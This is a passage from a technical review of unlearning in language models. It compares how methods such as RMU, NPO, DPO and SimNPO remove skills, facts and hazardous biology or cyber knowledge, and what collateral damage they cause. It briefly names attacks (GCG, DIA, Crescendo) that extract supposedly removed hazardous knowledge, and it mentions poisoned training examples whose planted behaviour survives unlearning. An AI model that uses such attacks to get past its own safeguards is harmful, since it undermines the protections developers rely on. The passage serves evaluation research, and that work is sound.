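| Hazardous biology texts | 22 of 42 | 15 | 7 |

Eight of the nine reversals come from one measure, which adjusts a sentence's likelihood for how much a file-compression program can shrink the sentence. Without that measure, most of the biology results are in the same direction as the results for the novel.

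The size of the gaps also depends on the model. For toxic comments, Llama 3 had a large gap in nine of 14 comparisons and Zephyr in only two, both reversals. RMU had somewhat more large gaps than NPO, with 43 in 63 comparisons against 34 in 63. The pattern found with random labels therefore also appears with methods designed for unlearning. The choice of forget set seems to make more difference than the choice between these two methods.

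One reason not to read 61.1% as a failure rate is that the procedure deliberately looks for boundary cases. When Jia and colleagues relaxed the required distance from the forget set, the gaps shrank, some almost to zero. A bigger concern is that the comparison uses scores after unlearning, not how much unlearning lowered them. A model wrote the new sentences, so they may have been easier to predict even before unlearning, which would produce a gap even if unlearning had affected both sets equally.

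Jia and colleagues also ran a test with natural text. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make the model forget one novel. Sentences in that novel's fan fiction tended to look less forgotten the further their activations were from the novel's. This evidence is weaker than it seems. The model had trained on the fan fiction directly, and the measure was designed to detect whether a text was in the training data, so it isn't surprising that it still detected the fan fiction.

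They mostly attribute these results to the measures, though they accept that the unlearning methods could be the cause. Either way, they argue, a good measure should report the worst case across the forget set and related text. That seems right for someone deciding whether to release a model.

### The same methods on three targets and two models

The experiments in *Reveal and Release* come closer to a fair test of evenness, because they apply the same methods to three different targets on both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Besides coding, the targets are toxic language and the ability to pick out people's names in a text. In this table, lower scores mean more forgetting:

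| Target | Model | Before | DPO | RMU | *Reveal and Release* method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems solved at first attempt | Llama 3 | 69.3% | 69.8% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| | Mistral | 52.6% | 51.6% | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Picking out people's names (F1 score) | Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| | Mistral | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Toxicity on provocative prompts | Llama 3 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
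| | Mistral | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

(F1 combines how many of the names the model found with how many of its answers were right. The toxicity score is the average, over prompts, of the most toxic of 25 replies.)

RMU cut the coding score by 70% on Llama 3 but by only 21% on Mistral. On names, the relative drop was larger on Mistral. RMU barely changed toxicity on either model, possibly because its inventors designed it for hazardous knowledge. How well RMU works therefore depends on both the target and the model.

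DPO is even less predictable. It had almost no effect on coding and only a moderate effect on Llama 3's recognition of names, but it reduced Mistral's score for names to zero. Mistral also lost nearly all its ability to recognise organisations, places and dates, so this looks like general damage rather than the removal of one skill.

The method proposed in *Reveal and Release* subtracts the add-on weights, adds back weights trained on the retain set, and then subtracts again. It produced a large drop in all six rows, which is the best sign in this section that a newer method can give more even results. But the scores aren't on a common scale, and toxicity fell much less (58% on Llama 3 and 50% on Mistral) than coding did.

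For coding, most of the effect seems to come from subtracting weights rather than from the self-written data. When the experimenters instead subtracted weights trained on the benchmark's reference solutions, the share of problems solved still fell to 1.9% on Llama 3 and 0.5% on Mistral.

### What a score of zero says about coding

On MBPP+, a stricter benchmark, Llama 3's score fell from 56.6% to 0%. *Reveal and Release* describes this as near-complete removal of coding ability, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

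The forget set came from the training portion of the MBPP benchmark, and the main test used its test portion. MBPP+ is MBPP with about 35 times as many checks on each program, so it isn't an independent test. A program that fails the ordinary checks will fail the stricter ones too. Since the model solved only 0.3% of the MBPP problems, a zero on MBPP+ adds very little information.

The forgetting spread to new problems, but these were also short, self-contained Python functions. The experiment doesn't show whether the model can still write another programming language, find a bug, explain what a program does, or change part of a large project. Someone worried about cyberattacks would care about those abilities at least as much.

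The score of zero could also mean that the model lost only the habit of replying with a function in the expected form. The subtracted weights capture everything about how the model answers MBPP questions, including this habit, and a model without it would score zero even if it could still describe a correct algorithm in words. Testing the model on a different coding benchmark, in a second language and with questions about existing code would help distinguish this from a loss of coding ability.

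The claim that the model kept its mathematical ability needs a similar qualification. Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 59.6% after the first subtraction. Training on the retain set recovered part of the loss, and the final score was 65.1%. But the retain set was GSM8K's training portion, so the final score partly reflects practice on this kind of problem. Mistral's GSM8K score rose from 37.6% to 44.1%, which suggests that the practice helped. A mathematics benchmark that the model hadn't trained on would have been a better check.

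### When behaviour and internal changes disagree

All of these results are about model outputs. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) also measured how much unlearning changes the model internally and whether the change is concentrated on the target. They tested 12 methods on four models.

Their main internal measure starts from the gradient of the loss, which describes how much the loss on a text would change if one weight changed slightly. For each weight i and each collection of texts C, they compute

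F_i(C) = average over texts x in C of (∂L(x)/∂θ_i)²

where L(x) is the model's loss on text x and θ_i is the weight. A large value means that predictions on those texts are sensitive to that weight. They then compare the whole list of values before and after unlearning:

internal change on C = ‖F_before(C) − F_after(C)‖ / ‖F_before(C)‖

They compute this for the hazardous material in WMDP, for neighbouring material that the model should keep, and for ordinary text from Wikipedia. A well-targeted method would produce the largest change on the hazardous material and small changes on the other two. They call the update a "no-op" if the change is below 1.5% everywhere, and "collateral dominant" if the neighbouring material changes at least as much as the hazardous material while ordinary text changes fairly little.

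RMU's class varied by model. It was a no-op on Qwen3 32B, partly localised on two Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr 7B. The difference between the last two classes can be slight. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed the hazardous material by 7.05% and the neighbouring material by 6.04%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points on the second figure. The Qwen3 result differs more from the others, but it doesn't show that larger models resist RMU, since stronger settings might have worked.

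The behavioural results on Llama 3.1 8B are no more uniform. Three of the 12 methods left accuracy on WMDP practically unchanged. Four reduced it to the level of guessing but badly damaged the model's general performance. The other five lowered it by 9% to 54% of its original value. These figures average biology and cybersecurity, so they could also hide a difference between the two subjects.

For the behavioural comparison, the neighbouring material consists of MMLU questions on virology, college biology and computer security. A method looks selective if accuracy falls more on WMDP than on these. This is how five of the methods compare on Llama 3.1 8B:

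| Method | Accuracy lost: hazardous | Accuracy lost: neighbouring | Internal change: hazardous | Internal change: neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| DPO | 9.3% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 17.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | 4.2% | 6.9% |

NPO and DPO look at least somewhat selective when measured by accuracy, but internally they changed the neighbouring material about twice as much as the target. The two measures of selectivity are practically uncorrelated across all 12 methods (−0.13), though this estimate is very imprecise because there are so few methods and three of them did nothing. But the disagreement between the two measures for DPO is far too large to be noise in the internal measure.

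Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the internal measure may detect changes that don't affect behaviour, or that the questions may miss damage that other tests would reveal. One of their results gives some support to the second explanation. DPO raised the model's perplexity on the hazardous texts by a factor of about 10 to the power of 31, which made it extremely bad at predicting them, yet the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. To answer those, a model only has to rank the right letter above three others, and it can apparently still do this when it has lost the ability to produce the text. The internal measure detects that loss of ability because it comes from the model's loss on the text.

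That doesn't make the internal measure a better test of removal, because a change in sensitivity could mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model suppresses it, or that the model now reaches the answer in a different way. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend using the measure to decide which models need further testing, which seems to be about all it can be used for.

Results also depend on what is being removed. On Llama 3.1 8B, NPO was poorly localised when the target was hazardous knowledge. When the target was a set of books from one fictional universe, NPO changed the target material by 13.29% and the neighbouring material by only 0.03%.

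### Losing the questions but keeping the skill

In most of these experiments, the forget set is a sample of something larger that the developer wants to remove. Yoon and colleagues consider the case where the model learned the skill from the forget set. They call an ability a "derived capability" if it plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond its examples. In their example of the stolen mathematical reasoning, the model may fail every original question after unlearning and still be just as good at the rest of mathematics.

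This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but related evidence comes from data poisoning, where an attacker plants examples in the training data to cause some unwanted behaviour. The attacker cares only whether the model behaves as intended, not whether it remembers the examples. Yoon and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which the forget set contained only the poisoned examples. Unlearning often failed to remove the behaviour across several kinds of attack and model.

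Tests for a derived capability should include problems of a different kind from those in the forget set. Neither the *Reveal and Release* coding experiment nor the random-label experiments include such a test.

Their standard of comparison is a model retrained without the forget set, which makes sense for a company that has to give up data it had no right to use. It is less useful for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill, because a model could match the retrained one perfectly and still have the skill from other data.

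## What happens to other abilities when one is targeted?

Targeting one ability usually damages others, sometimes more than the target itself. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they extended their random-label experiment. They trained the model on random answers for one task, tested it on all the others, and repeated this for every task. This produced a grid of forget ratios, with a row for each training task and a column for each test task.

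How much the model forgot depended more on the task tested than on the task used in training. Many tasks had a higher forget ratio after training on another task's random labels than after training on their own, which suggests that the training did not remove a specific skill. For example, a model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions accurately, but its answers about entailment became random. The model tended to do badly on language tasks whatever it had trained on, and tended to keep its ability on common-sense tasks. However, training on common-sense tasks did the most damage to other tasks.

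Some of this may come from the experiment's design. Runs ended early if test accuracy dropped below 50%. If that means accuracy on the task used in training, runs were short for fragile tasks but lasted all 100 epochs for resistant ones like PIQA. Common-sense tasks might do the most damage to other abilities simply because the model trained on them longest.

The baseline is a bigger concern. The forget ratio measures loss relative to fine-tuned accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the model in a cross-task run had been fine-tuned on the tested task. If it hadn't, the accuracy it never gained from fine-tuning would count as forgetting, even before training on random labels. That amount would be the same whichever task supplied the labels, so the forget ratio would vary mainly with the tested task, which is the pattern they found.

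### Does the training disturb answer selection?

If the pattern is real, random labels may disturb how the model chooses between options rather than any particular skill, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. All the tasks have two options, and training on coin-flip answers rewards the model for treating both options alike. The model would then fail first on tasks where it only slightly prefers the right answer, whichever task it was trained on. That would fit the weak link between low confidence and forgetting.

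But the single-task results give this idea little support. In some tasks the options are always the same words, such as "yes" and "no", so the model has to translate its judgement into a label. In others, such as ARC, each option has its own content. A problem with answer selection should hurt tasks with fixed labels more, but fixed labels are about as common among the tasks that fell to 0.50 (six of eight) as among those that stayed at 0.76 or above (five of seven).

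Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the idea, that the model just starts to favour one position in the list. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a model on ten four-option questions, with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 227 of the 240 versions right before unlearning and 114 afterwards, and accuracy fell whichever position the right answer was in. However, ten questions is a small sample, and a general weakening of the model's ability to choose would produce the same result.

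The result also depends on how answers are scored. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) scored an unlearned model both by the probability of the answer's letter and by the probability of its text. Further training restored the original accuracy with letter scoring but not with text scoring. A model can therefore regain its ability to pick a letter without a similar recovery in the probabilities it gives to the answers themselves.

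A cleaner test would train a model to choose at random between two meaningless options. If the model still lost its ability to judge entailment but kept its common sense, the content of the forget set could hardly be the cause.

### Text about a topic behaves differently

The choice of target matters more when the target is a body of text than when it is a skill. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and measured how much unlearning each set raised the model's perplexity on every topic. It used NPO, gradient ascent and UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy its own original predictions but with a lower score for the correct next token. With NPO and UNDIAL on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity consistently rose most on the topic the forget set came from.

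Gradient ascent did far more damage overall. On the same model, it multiplied perplexity by 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 on passages about different topics. The gap between same-topic and different-topic passages was much smaller when Su and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on different topics.

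Some topics were also more vulnerable than others, though the pattern was weaker than the one Zhang and colleagues found. The contrast between the two grids fits the answer-selection idea, since training on Wikipedia passages doesn't involve choosing between options. But the experiments also differ in their models, methods and measures, so the contrast isn't strong evidence for that idea.

### Does shared structure cause the damage?

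The usual explanation for damage to other knowledge is entanglement, meaning that the target shares internal representations with things the model should keep. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate it with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting either the fact or what "capital" means. Both satisfy the forgetting term in the training loss, but the second would also damage facts about every other country. Consistent with this, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that performance deteriorated most on the retained examples with representations closest to the forget set.

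Such correlations don't establish that entanglement causes the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether it does by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. They trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia. Biology articles could change only a reserved set of weights, about 2% of each layer, for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training, depending on the model. The longer this restriction lasted, the further apart biology and other subjects were in the model's activations, according to three different measures.

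Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from each model. They compared the damage to other subjects at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which corresponds to multiplying perplexity by about 1.5:

- **Weighted gradient ascent**, a variant of gradient difference that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently, did roughly four times less damage in the most separated models than in the one with ordinary training.
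- **RMU** also did roughly four times less damage, though it did very little in any of the models.
- **Weight divergence regularization** did about 1.3 times less damage, and the error bars overlap. This method trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. It has no forget term, which may be why separating biology made less difference.

Medicine, chemistry and earth science are close to biology and weren't in the retain set. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times less damage to them in the most separated models. For RMU there was no clear order.

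Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their altered training may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. The most obvious is where biology is stored. Their procedure gathers it into a small set of weights, so it may have been easier to remove because it was in one place, not because it shared less with other subjects. The six models also fall into two clusters, with most of the change between 40% and 60%, and under RMU the 20% model did about as well as the most separated ones. The results are therefore good evidence that the way a model organises knowledge affects the damage, but weaker evidence that the damage varies smoothly with entanglement. The experiments also used very small models and measured loss, not performance on tasks.

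### The choice of forget set

A developer can't easily reorganise a finished model's knowledge, but can choose the forget set. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied this choice for a narrow target. They wanted a model to stop reciting 50 chosen songs and books but still recite others and answer questions about the contents of all of them.

Even finding the relevant text is hard. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one training corpus, and people have put the lyrics in unlikely places such as a Python file and a food review. New songs can also quote older text. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so some of its lyrics were in the training data before the song existed.

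Jha and colleagues built some forget sets by searching training corpora for text that matched the chosen works. For comparison, they built another directly from the passages used in the test. A passage counted as recitable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the next 100.

With SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the search-based forget sets reduced the number of recitable passages from the chosen works by only about 21% on average across six models. They reduced it by 23–26% for works that were not targeted. The imbalance was much larger on Llama 3.1 8B, where the reductions were 17–29% for the chosen works and 51–56% for the others. As in the grid of Zhang and colleagues, training had a larger effect outside the target than on it.

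A forget set that contains exactly the right text can still do a lot of damage. Using the test passages as the forget set suppressed 99.4% of the chosen passages, but also 86.3% of the others. It lowered scores on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, by an average of 15.9 points.

The same forget set also had very different effects under different methods. These are averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B:

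| Forget set | Method | Chosen works suppressed | Other works suppressed | Average change on six general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of pretraining text | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Search of a later training mix | SimNPO | 6.8% | 20.1% | −0.6 |
| | UNDIAL | 92.9% | 86.5% | −5.3 |
| | RMU | 37.4% | 48.2% | −20.5 |
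| The test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

UNDIAL looks best here, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. SimNPO ran for one epoch with a weight of 0.125 on the forget loss, while UNDIAL and RMU ran for two epochs with a weight of 1. This lighter training could partly explain SimNPO's weak results on the search-based sets. The forget sets also differ in size, and a larger set means more updates to the model.

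None of the nine combinations is selective. That isn't very surprising, because the retain set was Wikipedia text, so no term in the loss protected the other songs and books. If the developer had wanted to remove the general ability to recite lyrics and books, forgetting that spread from 50 works to thousands of others would be a success. Forgetting has to spread beyond the training examples for removal to work on held-out ones, and the same spread is collateral damage when it reaches abilities the developer wanted to keep.

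### Harmless questions near a hazardous subject

For dangerous knowledge, the boundary between what should be removed and what should be kept falls within ordinary science. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) extends WMDP into WMDP++, which tests both sides of that boundary. It adds 100 harmless but specialised questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, all close to the hazardous subjects. It also includes attempts to extract the removed knowledge. One attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the right answer more likely. Two others, DIA and Crescendo, require only the ability to send the model text.

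These are the biology results, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Method | WMDP, asked plainly | WMDP, most successful attack | MMLU | Nearby harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original model | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| | RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| | ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| | NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
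| | OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr 7B | Original model | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| | RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| | ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| | NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| | SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| | OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

(ELM trains a model to answer as a novice would. OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting update so that it interferes less with what the model learns from the retain set.)

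RMU on Zephyr is the clearest case of damage that the usual tests don't detect. Accuracy fell by about one point on MMLU and by only three points on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but it fell by 51 points on the harmless questions close to the targeted topic.

Diamant and colleagues consider RMU by far the most robust method, since attacks recovered little from it. But on Llama 3 it lowered the MMLU score by a third and removed nearly all the nearby knowledge. In cybersecurity it lowered Llama 3's MMLU score to 23.0%, which is worse than guessing. A model that can't answer ordinary questions will also resist extraction, so robustness has to be judged together with the damage. The most-successful-attack score can also be misleading by itself. For SimNPO on Zephyr it is lower than the score without any attack, so asking directly produced more hazardous answers than any attack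 did.

GPT-5.2 wrote the harmless questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B answered every harmless biology question correctly but scored only 69.1% on WMDP. This is probably because the harmless questions are much easier than the "PhD-level" specified in the prompt, or because the wrong options make the answer obvious. With 100 questions, the standard error can be as high as five points, which is small enough to detect a 50-point drop but too large to rank methods with similar scores.

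### Lost knowledge or lost answers?

A model that scores low on these questions may still have the harmless knowledge. In another experiment, Diamant and colleagues put solved biology questions before each harmless one. The RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad versions of Llama 3 then all scored exactly 25%. A model that always gives the same letter would get that score if the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

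ELM had the opposite result on Zephyr. The model's accuracy on the harmless questions rose from 28% to 93% when it first saw other harmless questions with their answers. It had evidently kept most of the knowledge but couldn't use it without these examples. This is better evidence for a disturbance in answer selection than anything in Zhang and colleagues' grid, though it concerns different methods.

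It may also help explain why a similar benchmark, *RippleBench*, gave different results from WMDP++. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) generated 352,961 questions from Wikipedia articles at varying distances from the biology topics in WMDP, then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight lowered accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. But accuracy fell much less on questions about the closest topics than on WMDP itself, whereas in WMDP++ it often fell about as much on nearby questions as on the target ones.

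Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress the exact WMDP items and leave the surrounding concepts largely intact. That can't be quite right for RMU, which never trains on those items. The answer key may account for some of the gap. The right answer in RippleBench is C for 44.1% of the questions and B for 37.6%, so a damaged model that always answered C would score 44% on RippleBench but only about 25% on WMDP. The style of the questions may also matter, since GPT-5.2 wrote the harmless questions in WMDP++ to resemble WMDP in format and technical depth, while those in RippleBench test facts from encyclopedia articles.

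Open-ended questions avoid the problem of choosing a letter, and they also reveal damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from harmful texts in the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For example, a text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Unlearned models gave incomplete or nonsensical answers to as many as 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them.

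Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for failures on unrelated topics, and there the figure reached 98.7%. They kept only questions that had already produced the worst possible answers, so this figure mostly reflects how well the search worked, not how often an ordinary user would run into a failure. To fix these failures, they added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, but new failures appeared elsewhere.

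## Can the outcome be predicted before the training is run?

Nobody has yet found a predictor good enough to replace testing the model after training. Researchers have identified several properties of tasks, facts and models that correlate with how much fine-tuning removes, but most of these correlations are weak and some reverse under a different unlearning method. Because outcomes vary so much, a reliable predictor would help developers decide which skills aren't worth trying to remove, or where to look for whatever the training leaves behind.

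### Difficulty, confidence and variance

Most of this work is about facts. The main evidence on skills comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared each task's forget ratio with three measurements that don't require the random-label training.

The first was difficulty, measured as the model's accuracy after fine-tuning on the right answers. They found no consistent relationship between difficulty and the forget ratio. However, the two measures weren't independent, because the forget ratio is calculated partly from fine-tuned accuracy. If a task's fine-tuned accuracy were too high by chance, its forget ratio would be too high as well.

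They also tested whether confidence predicts forgetting, reasoning that a model more confident in its answers needs a larger change to its weights before those answers change. They measured confidence as the probability of the right option relative to the wrong one. Tasks with lower confidence tended to show more forgetting, and the abstract and results describe confidence as a weak or partial predictor. In the conclusion, however, they write that confidence does not predict whether a task is forgotten. The results section is probably the better guide, since it describes the plot, but the contradiction suggests that the relationship isn't strong.

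Zhang and colleagues treat confidence and difficulty as separate properties. With two options they are closely related, because the model is right whenever it gives the right option the higher probability, and confidence adds only the size of the gap between the two probabilities.

The third measurement was the total variance of the model's hidden states, which are its activations at one layer. Write h(x) for the activations at the last token of question x, and h̄ for their average over all the task's questions. Then

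total variance = average over x of ‖h(x) − h̄‖²

This is the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of the individual activations. It is small if the model represents all the questions in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues expected "broader" tasks, with more varied representations, to be harder to forget, and the results somewhat supported this. The measurement needs only some of the task's questions, without answers, and one pass through the model for each.

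It is less clear that total variance measures the breadth of a skill. Questions on many subjects would spread the activations out even if the skill were narrow, and a few very large activations could dominate the total. It is also unclear which layer was measured, because the description of the method gives the second-to-last and the caption of the plot gives the fifth-to-last.

The bigger limitation is that there are only 21 tasks. With that many, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation stronger than ±0.43 about one time in 20, and trying three predictors makes a chance finding more likely. Zhang and colleagues describe the relationships as weak or partial but don't give correlation coefficients. They also didn't choose a prediction rule using some tasks and then test it on others.

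### Which examples go first

None of these measurements predicted which individual examples the model would forget, so a developer couldn't use the model's confidence to pick out the questions it would most likely still answer correctly after training.

Zhang and colleagues found a modest tendency for the examples a model forgot last to be the ones it relearned first. They counted the epochs of random-label training before the model's confidence in the right answer fell to 0.6. Then they fine-tuned the same model on the right answers again and counted the epochs before its confidence climbed back to 0.6.

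This may be weak evidence about the examples themselves. The second round of fine-tuning started from the model produced by the forgetting, so an example forgotten late probably started closer to the threshold and needed a smaller change to cross it again. The analysis also leaves out examples the model never forgot, the ones a developer would most want to identify. The order of relearning can't be used to predict the outcome anyway, because somebody has to run the unlearning first to get it.

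### How often the model saw the fact

For facts, the most natural predictor is how often they appear in the pretraining data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested this in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* by controlling the frequency. They invented 10,000 people, wrote a biography of each, and trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million weights from scratch on the biographies. The training data included ten times as many versions of the biography for one group of people as for the others. It also included questions and answers about half of the people, so that the models learned to answer questions about the other half.

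Krishnan and colleagues then used unlearning to remove the answers to questions about either the frequent or the infrequent group. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography, such as one that begins "She worked at", it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the frequent group. They found similar results for other attributes, larger models and SimNPO.

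Refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know", was the only method for which frequency made no difference. It barely affected the model's knowledge of the facts, as accuracy on completing biographies never fell below 98% for either group.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters chose at random which people would appear often in the training data. However, the models were very small and the facts were invented. To test real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data is public, and counted how often the two halves of a fact appear within 200 tokens of each other. China and Beijing, for example, do so about 28 million times. For a similar loss of general performance, the model forgot rare facts about capitals, books and other subjects more thoroughly than frequent ones.

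The counts don't give developers a usable threshold. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, appear together 44,341 times and belong to the "rare" group of capitals, while the median for the "frequent" group of books is only 21,362. Few people outside the developer's company can count anything in the training data, and it isn't obvious what to count for a skill such as grammar or reasoning.

### Popular facts aren't always harder to remove

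Two later experiments use popularity on Wikipedia as a stand-in for frequency, and their results are much less consistent. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) compared the released Llama 3.1 8B with a copy first fine-tuned on the facts in question, mostly about cities. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) used general-knowledge questions from PopQA and fine-tuned every model on them before unlearning.

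This table shows how much the ROUGE-L score on the forget set changed, first for rare facts and then for popular ones. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a larger drop means more forgetting:

| Model and facts | Gradient ascent (rare / popular) | Gradient difference (rare / popular) | NPO (rare / popular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as released, cities | −0.22 / +0.15 | −0.23 / +0.14 | −0.24 / +0.16 |
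| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned first, cities | −0.64 / −0.73 | −0.23 / −0.72 | −0.56 / −0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned first, PopQA | −0.34 / −0.81 | −0.12 / 0.00 | −0.21 / −0.59 |
| Gemma 7B fine-tuned first, PopQA | −0.21 / −0.06 | −0.14 / −0.02 | −0.14 / −0.04 |

In the released Llama model, popular facts were harder to remove than rare ones with all three methods. After fine-tuning on the same facts, the model forgot the popular ones at least as much as the rare ones. One likely reason is that fine-tuning had taught the model both kinds of fact to nearly the same level, so the difference from pretraining mattered less. But in Gemma, popular facts were harder to remove even after fine-tuning, and on PopQA, Llama's result depended on the method.

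Both papers describe popular facts as harder to erase. This description fits the results better if "harder" includes damage to other knowledge. When gradient ascent removed popular PopQA facts from Llama, the score on retained facts fell from 0.99 to 0.41, compared with 0.87 when it removed rare facts.

The learning rate could matter more than the popularity of the facts. With a larger forget set of rare PopQA facts, gradient ascent at a rate of 0.00001 left Llama's score on those facts at 0.94. Doubling the rate cut it to 0.02, but the score on retained facts also fell, from 0.99 to 0.04. Borisiuk and colleagues recommend tuning the settings separately for rare and popular facts, which requires running the unlearning and measuring the result.

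### When two scores for the same model disagree

Predicting the outcome also requires choosing how to score the unlearned model, because different scoring methods can give different outcomes. Krishnan and colleagues gave OLMo a generation score, for which it answered a reworded question in its own words, and a probability score, for which it saw a question with an answer attached and they compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. For frequent facts, the probability score stayed at 99% or above even when the written answers had deteriorated.

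So the model could apparently still recognise an answer that it no longer produced. The 99% score is probably inflated, because the test pairs all seem to have been correct, and a model that replied "True" to everything would get a perfect score. But a bias towards "True" wouldn't explain why rare facts scored lower than frequent ones on the same test, so the score does carry some information about what the model kept.

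Measures of general ability also gave conflicting results. OLMo got worse at answering ordinary questions when the prompt contained no examples, but its scores didn't fall on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, which are scored from the probabilities the model assigns to the given options. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the damage.

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between probability and generation gets worse as models grow. Their evidence comes from small GPT-2 models, where the gap between answering questions and completing biographies widened with size. But both of those scores use text that the model wrote, so the gap doesn't measure that mismatch. They compared probabilities with written answers in only one size of OLMo, which can't show a trend. They do show that larger models, up to 210 million weights, kept more of the information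 in a form that questions didn't reveal.

Different scores can move in opposite directions. In the released Llama model, ROUGE-L rose on popular city facts after unlearning, which Borisiuk and colleagues interpreted as the model getting better at them. But accuracy, as judged by a second language model, fell by 10 to 12 points. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so a change in answer style could raise it without any gain in knowledge.

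### How connected a fact is

A fact's links to other facts could also affect whether it survives. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has unlearned the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer that it is a volcano. They found that related facts could undermine unlearning even when the model held them with low confidence.

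Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to turn connectedness into a prediction. They drew a network of the people, places and things in the Harry Potter books, linking any two that appear in the same chapter, and a similar network for US senators from Wikipedia. They picked a set R of central entities in each network and scored every prompt x with

score(x) = sum over entities n in x of freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n, R)

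Here freq(n) is the number of times the prompt names entity n, and hops(n, R) is the number of links between n and the nearest central entity. A prompt that names Harry once and one of his direct neighbours once scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85.

Each prompt has its own score, so two questions about the same fact can have very different scores. The score is also close to a count of the names in the prompt. An entity in the Harry Potter network has about 55 links on average, so most are probably only a step or two from a central character, and each mention of an entity that close adds at least 0.72 to the score.

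Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights and two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, retrains the model to continue the target text in generic ways. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. These are the correlations between a prompt's score and how factual the reply was:

| Version of the model | Correlation with factual recall |
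|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

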